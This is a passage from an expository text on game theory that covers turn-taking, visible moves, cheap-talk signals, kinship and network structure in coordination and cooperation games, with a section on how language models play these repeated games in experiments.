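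With so little to gain, neither friend holds out for long. Under the fixed arrangement, each insisted about 91% of the time and they took about six evenings to meet. With turn-taking, Lau and Mui's formula gives about 55% and two evenings. The average payoff, counting the delay, rises from just under 1 to about 1.36. Lau and Mui show that the friends do best by alternating every evening, because longer blocks make the first good turn more valuable again.

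Fearon's worry that a long future delays agreement applies most strongly where the parties cannot divide the advantage over time, as with the location of a headquarters or the text of a technical standard. When they can take turns, a longer future shrinks the advantage of going first towards zero.

Whether turn-takers can spread through a population is a separate matter. Suppose that friends meet for three evenings on average (w = 2/3), and that some people always insist, some always accommodate and some use the later version of Lau and Mui's strategy, insisting about 57% of the time until they meet. Their total payoffs are as follows:

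| | Partner takes turns | Partner always insists | Partner always accommodates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take turns** | 3.35 | 1.01 | 2.47 |
| **Always insist** | 2.02 | 0 | 6 |
| **Always accommodate** | 1.23 | 3 | 0 |

Once everybody takes turns, neither of the other types can invade. In a population of two thirds insisters and one third accommodators, everyone earns 2, but a lone turn-taker earns only 1.5. A fixed insister and a fixed accommodator meet every evening, while a turn-taker keeps falling out of step with both. If insisters and accommodators stay in balance with each other, turn-takers do better than either once their share passes about 23%. Repetition again produces two stable outcomes, and the threshold between them is close to the 25% that tit-for-tat needs in the donation game.

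### Turn-taking in simulations, people and chimpanzees

Turn-taking can evolve in simulations, even when players have no foresight and cannot communicate. Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, used a genetic algorithm, a program that mutates and recombines strategies and keeps the successful ones. Mutual cooperation evolved in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in chicken, while strategies that alternate took over almost completely in the battle of the sexes and a related game called Leader. The form that reciprocity takes therefore depends on the game.

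Turn-taking does not always evolve. In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) simulated animals that met repeatedly over a resource and could escalate to a fight. A gene controlled how winning changed an animal's willingness to escalate against the same opponent next time. If winning made it more willing, one animal in each pair became permanently dominant, and if winning made it less willing, the pair took turns. When the resource was valuable, only dominance evolved. When it was worth little, some populations evolved dominance and others turn-taking, and each resisted invasion by the other.

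The reason is similar to the one in the table above. Dominance-seekers beat turn-takers in direct contests because they persist for longer. Turn-takers do better among themselves because they seldom fight and their fights are short. Whichever type is common therefore has the advantage. Franz and colleagues suggest that biologists may have overlooked turn-taking in animals, because the equal societies it produces look like those in which nobody can monopolise food.

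Adults in the laboratory usually learn to alternate if their payoffs are symmetric. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, report that pairs fail to coordinate up to 60% of the time in the one-shot game, but that players took turns in more than 80% of repeated games in an experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues. Lau and Mui, reviewing three experiments on related games, found that pairs commonly fail to coordinate at first and then alternate one round at a time. *The Coordination Gap*, a 2026 paper on measuring alternation, recounts an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which turn-taking was much more common when the game was played in real time. That fits the work of Unakafov and colleagues on players who can see each other's moves.

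Unequal payoffs make alternation harder because more than one arrangement can seem fair. Romero and Zhang had 144 students play repeated games lasting between 67 and 142 rounds. One player earned between 10 and 50 points from their favourite outcome, the other earned 10 from theirs, and whoever gave way got nothing. When the larger prize is 20, a pair can maximise its total by always choosing the 20-point outcome, alternate for averages of 10 and 5, or choose the 10-point outcome twice as often so that each player averages about 6.7.

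Whenever the payoffs were unequal, pairs coordinated in fewer than half of cases. Most that succeeded equalised their earnings or compromised between equality and the highest total, and very few maximised the total. Students who started with the most unequal game were more likely to equalise earnings later, and those who started with the symmetric game were more likely to keep alternating evenly. All of these students had a long future together and several good equilibria available, but they had difficulty agreeing on one, which supports the reply to the equilibrium-selection view.

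Children learn to take turns early. *One for You, One for Me* (Melis, Grocke and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which pairs of children used a device with two trays. Each tray held a reward for only one child, and both children had to pull the same tray to get it, which destroyed the reward on the other. Over 24 trials, 24 pairs of five-year-olds obtained a reward for one of the children 99.5% of the time, and most pairs took turns from the start or soon afterwards. Pairs aged three and a half succeeded in 62.3% of trials, and eight of the 24 pairs found no solution at all. The younger children demanded the reward whether or not they had just had it, while the five-year-olds demanded it less often after a win.

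Twelve chimpanzees succeeded in 64% of trials but alternated in only 6.1%, and their cooperation declined over the sessions. In 42% of the failures, both animals were at the device but could not agree on a side. In the other failures, at least one had walked away.

This game is harsher than the concert game because the partner who gives way gets nothing. Pulling for the other player makes sense only if it leads to rewards in later turns, so taking turns here requires some of the reciprocity that the donation game does. The children could also talk, and nine pairs of five-year-olds explicitly agreed to take turns. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the difference between the species is due to planning and how much to language.

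### Language models in the same two games

Researchers have also run both games on large language models, which receive the payoffs and the history of play as text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all from 2023 or before. The models played 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. A model's score was its total payoff divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4, the strongest, scored 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes the battle of the sexes.

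The high score in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly reflects a measure that rewards selfish play. Against a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. That is consistent with equilibrium play in a game with a known last round, though it considerably lowers both players' payoffs. GPT-4 started to forgive when told that the other player could make mistakes.

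In the battle of the sexes, players scored 10 for meeting at their own favourite and 7 for meeting at the other's. Against a partner that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, even though it predicted the partner's moves correctly from the fifth round when asked. They therefore met in half the rounds, and GPT-4 scored 50 points over ten rounds instead of the 85 it would have scored by following the pattern. When Akata and colleagues had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate. In a further experiment with 195 people, those who played against GPT-4 prompted this way scored higher in the battle of the sexes than those who played against the ordinary version, but their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not differ detectably.

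Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they differed far more in cooperation than in coordination. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds, when people typically do so 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as if it had applied backward induction only to the last round.

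All 25 models had coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. These rates pool several coordination games, so they cannot be used to tell whether the models now take turns. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book published in October 2026, still bases its account of turn-taking on the GPT-4 result.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably help. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models coordinated almost everywhere when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, one of the two players began to push for its own preference and coordination got worse. Predicting the partner's move, which helped GPT-4, is a narrower task than reasoning in general.

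Copies of one model face a particular difficulty in the concert game. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of a model that know they share an identity can coordinate in a single round without communicating. In most two-player games, they did better than the Nash equilibrium predicts, especially when they had to choose the same action to succeed. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse than that benchmark in anti-coordination games and in the battle of the sexes. This may be because, in the insist-and-accommodate form of the concert game, two identical players who reason identically will both insist or both accommodate, and so spend the evening apart.

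## Seeing, signalling and talking before acting

Players who meet repeatedly learn what a partner did last time, and often they can also see what the partner is doing now. Two monkeys reaching for food can watch each other, and if one is already close to the grapes, the other can avoid a fight by turning to the carrot. Unakafov and colleagues, who give this example, simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma and a version of the concert game, and in both they gave players a chance of seeing the partner's move before choosing. Because the change was the same in both games, the simulations come close to a controlled test of whether a mechanism that matters for cooperation also matters for coordination.

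Each player has a probability p of seeing the partner's choice before making their own. At most one player can do this in any round, so p cannot exceed 0.5 if both are equally fast on average. At p = 0 neither player sees the other's choice before acting, and at p = 0.5 one of them always does.

Unakafov and colleagues ran 80 simulations of a billion generations, with players who remembered one round. A strategy was a list of 12 probabilities, one for each combination of the four possible previous outcomes and the three things a player might see now (one action, the other action, or nothing). Strategies spread by the replicator equation, new random ones appeared about every 100 generations, and players occasionally made mistakes. The Prisoner's Dilemma had T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They used the version of the concert game in which friends who meet get 4 and 3 and two insisters get 2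 each.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most successful strategy at low visibility was win–stay, lose–shift, which is the all-or-none rule with k = 1. In the concert game, a strategy called leader–follower took over as visibility rose. Its users insist unless they see the partner insisting, so the faster player insists and the slower one accommodates. The shares below are averages over all generations:

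| Chance of seeing the partner's move | Win–stay, lose–shift in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Leader–follower in the concert game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 100% |

At high visibility, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma became rare, while coordination in the concert game became quick and reliable. With no visibility, most players of the concert game were "challengers". Two challengers both insist until one gives way by mistake, and that player then keeps giving way until the next mistake starts a new contest. If each player makes a mistake once in a thousand moves, a contest lasts 500 rounds on average.

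Part of the contrast comes from how Unakafov and colleagues counted success. They classed a run of the Prisoner's Dilemma as cooperative if its average payoff exceeded 90% of 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. At p = 0.5, a leader–follower strategy also appeared in this game, in which the first player to move defects and the second cooperates. Its users average 2.5, too little to count as cooperation, whereas leader–followers in the concert game average the maximum of 3.5. But visibility did do harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the average payoff fell to around 2. When the reward for mutual cooperation, R, was above 3.2, cooperative strategies prevailed at every level of visibility, although higher visibility still reduced their share.

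### Why visibility has opposite effects

Suppose that everybody in the concert game, with its usual payoffs of 2 and 1, is a leader–follower. A friend who has to choose blind could insist or accommodate. Insisting earns 2 if the partner sees it and gives way, which happens with probability p, and nothing if neither sees the other, because then both insist. Accommodating earns 1 in both cases, which together have probability 1 − p. Insisting is therefore better if

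$$2p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The payoffs in the simulations give the same threshold of one third. Below it, a blind player does better to accommodate when everyone else insists, so the population keeps a mixture of insisting and accommodating. Above it, leader–follower is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, and visibility also undoes the unequal conventions. If everyone always goes to Bach, a Stravinsky lover then gains on average by setting off early for the Stravinsky concert and hoping that the partner notices.

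A move that the partner sees affects the outcome more than a label such as who texted first. When texting first was only a label, "insist if first" and "insist if second" were equally stable. But if one friend is already sitting in the concert hall, the other can only join them or spend the evening alone, so the friend who acts first gets the concert they prefer.

In the donation game, seeing a partner's choice lets players refuse to help defectors, but it also lets them exploit partners who have already helped. Suppose that everyone helps unless they see the partner refusing. A player who never helps earns 3(1 − p), which is less than the others' 2 if p is above 1/3, so visibility can deter defection much as repetition and reputation do. But a player who helps only when they cannot see the partner's choice earns 2 + p, so this strategy spreads. Once everyone uses it, each earns 2(1 − p),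 while a player who never helps earns 3(1 − p). Unakafov and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of the one-shot game consists of defection. Similarly, in the repeated game, win–stay, lose–shift could give way to a version that defected whenever it saw the partner's move.

Seeing a partner's move makes it easier to defect against one who helps and to give way to one who insists, the best reply in each case. It should also help stag hunters, because a hunter who sees the partner set out for the stag does best to follow. If hare hunters respond in this way, a newcomer who sets out for the stag when unable to see the partner's choice averages 7p, compared with 3 for hunting hare, so a population of hare hunters stops being stable when p is above 3/7.

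Players benefit from moving first in the concert game and second in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so if reaction times could evolve, players would become as fast as possible in the first game and as slow as possible in the second. Unakafov and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same average speed. Leader–followers' equal shares depend on this assumption, because a friend who was usually faster would usually get their favourite concert.

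### People and macaques at a transparent screen

Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, tested a game of this kind on 19 pairs of people and nine pairs formed from six macaques. The two players sat face to face on either side of a transparent touchscreen, and each touched a red or a blue target. Earlier solo training had taught one player to expect a larger reward from red and the other from blue. Both received a bonus if they chose the same target, but nobody explained the payoffs to them.

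Ten of the human pairs took turns, either trial by trial or in blocks. Five settled on one colour, which favoured one player throughout, and four never coordinated successfully. Understanding the payoffs seems to have mattered, since 14 of the 20 people who took turns could describe the payoff structure afterwards, compared with one of the other 18.

All nine macaque pairs learned to coordinate, but none took turns. Five pairs settled on one colour and four on one side of the screen. Because the computer decided at random which colour appeared on which side, two monkeys that always touched the left target each got their favourite colour about half the time. Their median joint reward was not significantly lower than that of the human pairs.

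Two macaques did learn to vary their choices after training with a human partner. They chose the faster animal's favourite, much as leader–followers do. People, by contrast, switched away from their own favourite as often as towards it, so their turn-taking did not depend on winning a race. One pair of monkeys is little evidence about a species, but the comparison shows that visible moves can support coordination among players who make no effort to be fair.

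### The secret handshake

Players can also send signals before they act. The simplest signals, which economists call cheap talk, don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed that such a signal can move a population out of a poor equilibrium.

Suppose that everyone hunts hare, and a few newcomers wear a feather. They hunt stag with anyone else who wears one and hare with everybody else. Against the residents they earn 3, as the residents do, and against each other they earn 4. If y is the share of feather-wearers, they earn 3 + y, and the replicator equation gives

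$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2(1-y).$$

This is positive for any y between 0 and 1, so the invasion barrier of three quarters has disappeared. The spread starts slowly, taking about 100 units of time to go from 1% to half the population. When everybody wears a feather, someone who wears one but hunts hare earns 3 instead of 4, so the good outcome lasts.

By then the feather no longer distinguishes anyone. Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, studied this kind of effect in stag hunts and a bargaining game. Signals greatly changed the sizes of the basins of attraction, even where they carried no information at the final equilibrium. An analysis of the equilibrium alone would miss this effect because it happens before the population reaches equilibrium.

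In the donation game, the same newcomers would help only other feather-wearers. They earn 2y among defectors, who earn nothing, so they begin to spread. But a defector who puts on a feather earns 3y, so these imitators replace the newcomers until everyone has a feather and nobody helps. A new signal can then start the process again. Robson concluded that the better outcome could be reached temporarily but not permanently. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found in simulations that these temporary periods of cooperation can be long if new signals keep appearing. Cooperation lasted longest when the payoff from mutual cooperation was much higher than from mutual defection and the gain from exploiting a cooperator was small.

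Repetition makes the handshake's effect permanent in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. With three rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn 6 each, while a defector who copies their signal earns only 3 against them. The signal lets tit-for-tat players spread from less than the quarter of the population they would otherwise need. Robson thought this seemed to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable".

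A feather that all newcomers share is no use in the concert game. Two feather-wearers recognise each other, but they still don't know which of them should insist. The signal helps only if some people have it and others don't. Suppose that a feather-wearer insists when meeting someone without a feather, who accommodates, and that pairs who look alike fall back on the usual mixture, which is worth 2/3 to each. If x is the share of feather-wearers, they earn

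$$\tfrac{2}{3}x + 2(1-x),$$

and the others earn x + (2/3)(1 − x). The two are equal when x is 0.8, and the population stays there. The average payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.93, and 62% of pairs meet instead of 44%. Imitation limits the signal's value here without destroying it, because a feather stops helping its wearer when everyone has one.

### Announcing what you will do

Human players can tell each other their intentions. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) let students send non-binding messages about their intended choice before they played. In some sessions one player sent a message, in others both did at the same time, and in a further version both sent messages over three rounds.

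Later studies ran similar tests on other games. The table gives the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium or, in the stag hunt, the better equilibrium. The figures come from two reviews, Crawford's *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998) and Agranov's *Communication in Games*. For the battle of the sexes without messages, Crawford gives 41% and Agranov gives 48%.

| Game | No messages | One player sends | Both send |
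|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 41% or 48% | 95% | 55%, or 63% with three rounds |
| Stag hunt | Almost 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Chicken | 48% | 53% | |

Letting one player send a message nearly solves the battle of the sexes. With a single sender, the pair almost always met at the sender's favourite place. Letting both players send messages brings most of the problem back, because each has a reason to announce their own favourite.

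Joseph Farrell had analysed this in 1987. In his model, players act on their announcements if these fit together, and otherwise ignore them and play as they would have without talking. With the concert game's payoffs, the announcements then work exactly like the feathers. Each friend announces "insist" 80% of the time, the announcements fit in 32% of pairs, and 62% of pairs end up meeting. Further rounds add little, because a friend who expects another chance to talk has more reason to hold out. With two rounds, each first announces "insist" 94% of the time, and 66% of pairs meet. However many rounds there are, the friends never meet more than two thirds of the time, and neither earns more than the 1 they would get by always giving way. Cooper and colleagues' students played for different payoffs, but their results have the same pattern, and Crawford judges them very close to Farrell's predictions.

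Farrell's limit depends on what the players can say, and they can do much better if they agree beforehand on how to use random messages. For example, the friends can each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, then go to Bach if the words match and to Stravinsky if they differ. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other cannot change the odds. The words serve as a shared coin toss, so the friends always meet and each averages 1.5. In most of these experiments, the players could only name an action, so they could not do this. Agranov notes that free-form conversation might substantially change the results.

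Crawford later reconsidered Farrell's analysis in *Let's talk it over*, replacing its equilibrium assumptions with players who reason only a few steps ahead. The limits of communication look very different under this change, so the close match between Farrell's analysis and the experiments does not show that people reason as Farrell assumed.

In the stag hunt, messages reassure the players. Each hunter already wants the better outcome but needs to know that the other will go along with it, which is why messages from both hunters did better than a message from one. This advantage is not consistent, though: Agranov finds across several later studies that one-way messages work very well in stag hunts and that the effect of two-way messages varies more.

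### Which messages are worth believing

Charness gives a test that explains much of the table. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the other player to believe it only when it is true. In the concert game, "I'm going to Bach" is self-signalling because a friend who means it wants company there, while a friend who plans to go to Stravinsky would gain nothing by sending the other to Bach.

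In the donation game, a player who says "I'll help" wants the partner to help whether or not the player means it, so a selfish listener should ignore the promise. Agranov reports that talking can increase cooperation in social dilemmas, which this argument doesn't predict. Binding promises would be different because they change the payoffs.

Chicken also fails the test. A driver prefers the other driver to stop whether or not they plan to stop themselves, so they might say "I'm going" either way. This may be why a single message raised coordination by only five points in chicken, though it was very effective in the battle of the sexes.

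In the stag hunt, whether talk is credible depends on the payoffs. In the usual version, a hare hunter earns the same whatever the partner does, and so has no reason to lie. In the variant where two hare hunters get 2.9 each, a hare hunter earns slightly more when the partner hunts stag, and so would like the partner to believe "I'll hunt stag". Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk must be useless in such games. Crawford describes an experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton that compared the two versions. Players announced the better equilibrium equally often in both, but the announcements were far less credible when the sender stood to gain from being believed. A payoff difference that barely moves the border between the basins of attraction can therefore have a large effect on the credibility of talk.

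Credible talk also affects who benefits. In an experiment that Agranov describes, one of three people had to volunteer for a costly task, and one of the three could send a message first. Senders mostly said they would not volunteer, one of the others usually did, and the sender received the whole gain in efficiency. A fair suggestion from outside the game avoids this problem. Crawford reports that a public suggestion raised coordination from 40% to 98% when all the equilibria were efficient and equal. When the suggested equilibrium favoured one player, only 16% followed the suggestion.

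### When preferences are private

So far, each friend has known which concert the other prefers. The economists Yuval Heller and Christoph Kuzmics dropped this assumption and asked which equilibria would survive if the players could always talk again and renegotiate. In these equilibria, the players always go to the same concert, and they choose the one both prefer if there is one. They reveal which concert they prefer, but not how strongly. Heller and Kuzmics also found that these equilibria are evolutionarily stable.

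It makes sense to restrict signals to which outcome a player prefers, and not how strongly. If two friends both prefer Bach, each gains by saying so. If they disagree and the one who cares more gets their way, both will exaggerate how much they care, and their claims become uninformative. In a battle of the sexes experiment that Agranov reviews, some players did overstate how much they valued their favourite outcome. Free-form messages still raised coordination to 85% and almost doubled payoffs. When two players claimed different values, they usually chose the favourite of the one who claimed more.

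Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, found more honesty, with about 80% of messages truthful. Players earned more when only one of them could speak. One-way talk seems to keep its advantage when preferences are private, even though the speaker learns less about the listener.

### Signals that cost something

Biologists have usually explained costly signals, such as a peacock's tail, as proof of quality that a weak individual could not produce. In another account, a signal's value depends on how others currently respond to it. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulated this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Each of 1,800 agents could send any of 100 signals, whose costs ranged from 0 to 0.5. Each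 agent also inherited a rule about which signals to answer with cooperation. The signals initially had no meaning.

Cooperation survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game without taking over, and it became almost universal in the stag hunt. In all three games, how common a signal was depended more on its net payoff, including the benefit of the cooperation it attracted, than on the payoff lost by sending it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simulations resemble a succession of secret handshakes. A rare signal attracts cooperation, defectors start using it, and the population moves on to another. In the stag hunt, agents had no such exploitation to escape, so they settled on a few signals that reduced their payoff only slightly.

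To find out what the signals contributed, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote a simpler model that tracks only the average frequency of each signal and response. In this model, cooperation persisted in snowdrift and the stag hunt but collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding a bonus for rare signals restored cooperation, which supports the idea that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the short period before defectors catch up. The bonus was an assumption that stood in for effects the simpler model leaves out.

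The other two results are weaker evidence about the effect of signals. In this model, the average advantage of cooperating over defecting is the same as in a game without signals. With Abolhasani and colleagues' stag hunt payoffs, cooperation spreads without signals once its frequency exceeds one third, compared with three quarters in Skyrms's stag hunt. Near-universal cooperation is therefore much easier to reach in their version, and it is hard to tell how much the signals added.

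Their snowdrift game would also settle at one third cooperators without signals. Here too, a pair earns the same total whether one player cooperates or both do (1 + 5 or 3 + 3), so the share of cooperative acts understates how well the players do. A better test of a signal in snowdrift is whether it makes mutual defection less common.

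## Kinship, competing groups and networks

Repetition, signals and visible moves help players respond to their partners, but cooperation can also spread among players who treat everybody alike, as long as helpers mostly meet other helpers. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, observe that explanations of cooperation typically look for some way to make this happen. When players with the same strategy meet more often than they would by chance, the pattern is called assortment. It can arise because relatives interact, because people copy their neighbours, or because groups compete. In the concert game, though, two insisters miss each other and so do two accommodators, so assortment pairs players who fail to coordinate.

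### Relatives

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out how relatives should treat each other. His theory uses relatedness, r, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent from a common ancestor. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

Suppose that players inherit a fixed action in the donation game. With probability r the partner carries the same gene and acts the same way, and otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. If x is the share of helpers, a helper meets another helper with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets a helper with probability (1 − r)x. Helping costs 1 and brings the partner 3, so

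$$f_{\text{help}} - f_{\text{defect}} = 3[r+(1-r)x] - 1 - 3(1-r)x = 3r - 1.$$

The share of helpers cancels out, so helping spreads from any starting point if r is above 1/3 and dies out if r is below it. This is an instance of Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads if the benefit multiplied by r exceeds the cost. With these payoffs, full siblings should help each other and half-siblings should not. In *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, Bergstrom (2000) considers animals that share a mother and, with probability s, a father. Their relatedness is 1/4 + s/4, so helping spreads among them if s is above 1/3.

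Assortment also helps stag hunters. Hunting stag earns 4[r + (1 − r)x] and hunting hare still earns 3, so the border between the basins of attraction falls from 3/4 to (3/4 − r)/(1 − r). Among full siblings (r = 1/2), stag hunting takes over once more than half the population does it.

In the concert game, insisting earns 2(1 − r)(1 − x) and accommodating earns (1 − r)x. The factor 1 − r reduces both payoffs equally, so the population still settles at two thirds insisters, but the average payoff falls to

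$$(1-r)\times\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Siblings earn 1/3 on average, half of what strangers earn. Clones always act alike, never meet at a concert and earn nothing.

Relatives do better if they inherit a tendency instead of a fixed action. Suppose a gene sets the probability p of insisting, and each carrier decides independently on the night. Two carriers then meet with probability 2p(1 − p) and average 3p(1 − p) each. If everyone else insists with probability q, a carrier of a new gene earns

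$$r\cdot 3p(1-p) + (1-r)\,[2p(1-q) + (1-p)q].$$

The population is stable when no small change in p raises this amount and q equals p, which gives

$$p = \frac{2+r}{3+3r}.$$

Strangers insist two thirds of the time, as before, while siblings insist five ninths of the time and clones half the time. The average payoff rises from 0.67 for strangers to 0.74 for siblings and 0.75 for clones. Clones have identical interests but still get only half of the 1.5 that a convention would bring, because they have no way to tell which one should give way. Since they also have identical instructions, the best they can do is each toss a coin.

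### Why the two calculations differ

Hamilton's idea of inclusive fitness adds r times the relative's payoff to a player's own payoff. Maynard Smith proposed replacing the ordinary payoffs in a game with these totals and then finding its ESS. Bergstrom recounts how Alan Grafen used the Hawk–Dove game in 1979 to show that this method gives the wrong answer when each animal has a fixed action.

The concert game has the same difficulty. In a population of accommodators, an insister earns 2 and its accommodating sibling earns 1, so the insister's inclusive fitness is 2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Its actual average payoff is 1, because half the time the sibling also carries the gene for insisting and both earn nothing. Inclusive fitness counts the sibling's payoff of 1 because the sibling may carry the gene, but a sibling who carries it never earns that 1.

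In the donation game, the two counts agree because help is worth 3 whatever the recipient does. A helper among defectors has an inclusive fitness of 3r − 1, and its average payoff is 2r − (1 − r), which is also 3r − 1. Bergstrom calls such games additive and shows that Hamilton's rule can fail in other games. The counts also agree for players who randomise. Grafen found that in this case the shortcut "amazingly happens to give the correct answer". A slight change in p barely affects the chance that both relatives depart from the usual behaviour at once, so the term that makes the counts differ disappears.

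Taylor and Nowak's table for kin selection also divides the totals by 1 + r. This shortcut is correct for the donation game, but for siblings with fixed actions in the concert game it would give an average payoff of 0.74, more than twice the true figure.

Kinship makes a convention harder to break if siblings can tell their roles apart. Suppose the older sibling insists and the younger gives way. Bergstrom shows that inclusive fitness is the right measure here if separate, unlinked genes govern an animal's behaviour in each role. A younger sibling who insists loses 1 and also makes the older one lose 2, which counts half, for a total loss of 2. By the same calculation, an older sibling who gives way loses 2.5. Among strangers these losses are 1 and 2, so relatedness strengthens the disadvantaged side's reason to comply more than the favoured side's.

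### Copying the neighbours

On a network, players meet only their neighbours and copy only their neighbours, so a successful strategy tends to surround itself with copies. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that a single number, σ, captures how a population's structure affects which of two strategies is more common in the long run. In the notation of the general payoff table, selection favours A over B if

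$$\sigma a + b > c + \sigma d.$$

The value of σ depends on the network, how players replace or copy each other, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. In a large population that mixes evenly, σ is 1 and the rule becomes the test for risk dominance.

The proof assumes weak selection, meaning that the game makes only a small difference to anyone's success. The condition then depends on a weighted sum of the four payoffs. Exchanging the names A and B cannot change which strategy wins, so the weights on a and d must have the same size, and so must those on b and c. Only the ratio of these two sizes matters, and that ratio is σ.

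Its value is easy to find on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. Under death–birth updating, a random player dies or drops their strategy, and each neighbour's strategy takes the place with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. Suppose a block of A-players borders a block of B-players.

- If the A-player at the border dies, the rivals for the place are an A-player earning 2a and a B-player earning c + d.
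- If the B-player at the border dies, the rivals are an A-player earning a + b and a B-player earning 2d.

Adding the two cases, A gains ground on average if 3a + b > c + 3d, so σ is 3.

If everyone has k neighbours, the population is large and mutations are rare, Tarnita and colleagues give

$$\sigma = \frac{k+1}{k-1},$$

which is 5/3 for four neighbours and 9/7 for eight. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, explain values above 1 by clustering, which makes payoffs between like players count for more. Not every network has this effect. On a star, where one player in the centre links to all the others, σ is 1. It is also 1 on any large network with equal numbers of neighbours under birth–death updating, where a player chosen from the whole population by fitness replaces a random neighbour.

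The rule treats the running examples very differently under death–birth updating:

| Game and favoured strategy | Condition | Numbers of neighbours that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, helping | σ > 2 | 2 |
| Skyrms's stag hunt, stag | σ > 3 | None (2 gives a tie) |
| Stag hunt with the stag worth 5 each, stag | σ > 3/2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Concert game, insisting | 2 > 1 | Any |

In the donation game, this agrees with Nowak and colleagues' simpler rule that the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed k. Structure affects the stag hunt if the stag is valuable enough. In the concert game, both payoffs multiplied by σ are zero, so insisters outnumber accommodators whatever the structure.

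The σ rule doesn't show how many friends meet. For that, Taylor and Nowak's table for networks is more useful. With four neighbours, it changes the payoff for insisting against an accommodator from 2 to 2.1 and the reverse payoff from 1 to 0.9, which moves the stable share of insisters from 2/3 to 0.7. But neighbours now resemble each other. Under weak selection, copying creates the same assortment as a relatedness of 1/(k − 1), here 1/3, and only 28% of neighbouring pairs meet, compared with 44% in a population that mixes evenly. (Hamilton's rule with this value would be slightly too generous to helpers, because two rivals for an empty place have the dead player as a common neighbour, and differ only in their other k − 1 neighbours.)

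On a ring without mutation, copying neighbours never increases the number of pairs that meet. If a player's two neighbours act alike, the newcomer who replaces that player acts like both of them and meets neither. If the neighbours differ, the newcomer meets exactly one, as the previous player did. Once everyone descends from the same player, no pairs meet.

Assortment need not come from physical space. Tarnita and colleagues consider players who interact only with people who share a visible trait. If the trait varies along one dimension and changes often enough, σ approaches 1 + √3 (about 2.7), which is enough for selection to favour cooperation in the donation game. In another model, people belong to several groups and copy both the behaviour and the memberships of those who do well. Nowak and colleagues note that σ can then grow without limit if there are many groups and each person belongs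 to only a few. A σ that large would favour hunting stag in Skyrms's example. For friends deciding on a concert, σ again drops out of the condition.

Taylor and Nowak suggest that direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, kin selection, group selection and networks all produce assortment, meaning that they make cooperators more likely to cooperate with each other than with defectors. They regard assortment as a consequence of these mechanisms, not as a mechanism itself. If they are right, most of the mechanisms that researchers on cooperation have collected produce assortment, which the concert game does not need. Repetition still helps in that game, but by giving the friends a shared history they can use to work out whose turn it is.

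### Compact clusters and thin threads

Simulations can handle strong selection, which is useful because real interactions can matter a great deal to those involved. Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known result in 1992. They placed players on a square grid with eight neighbours each and let everyone copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. They found that cooperators could survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma by forming clusters.

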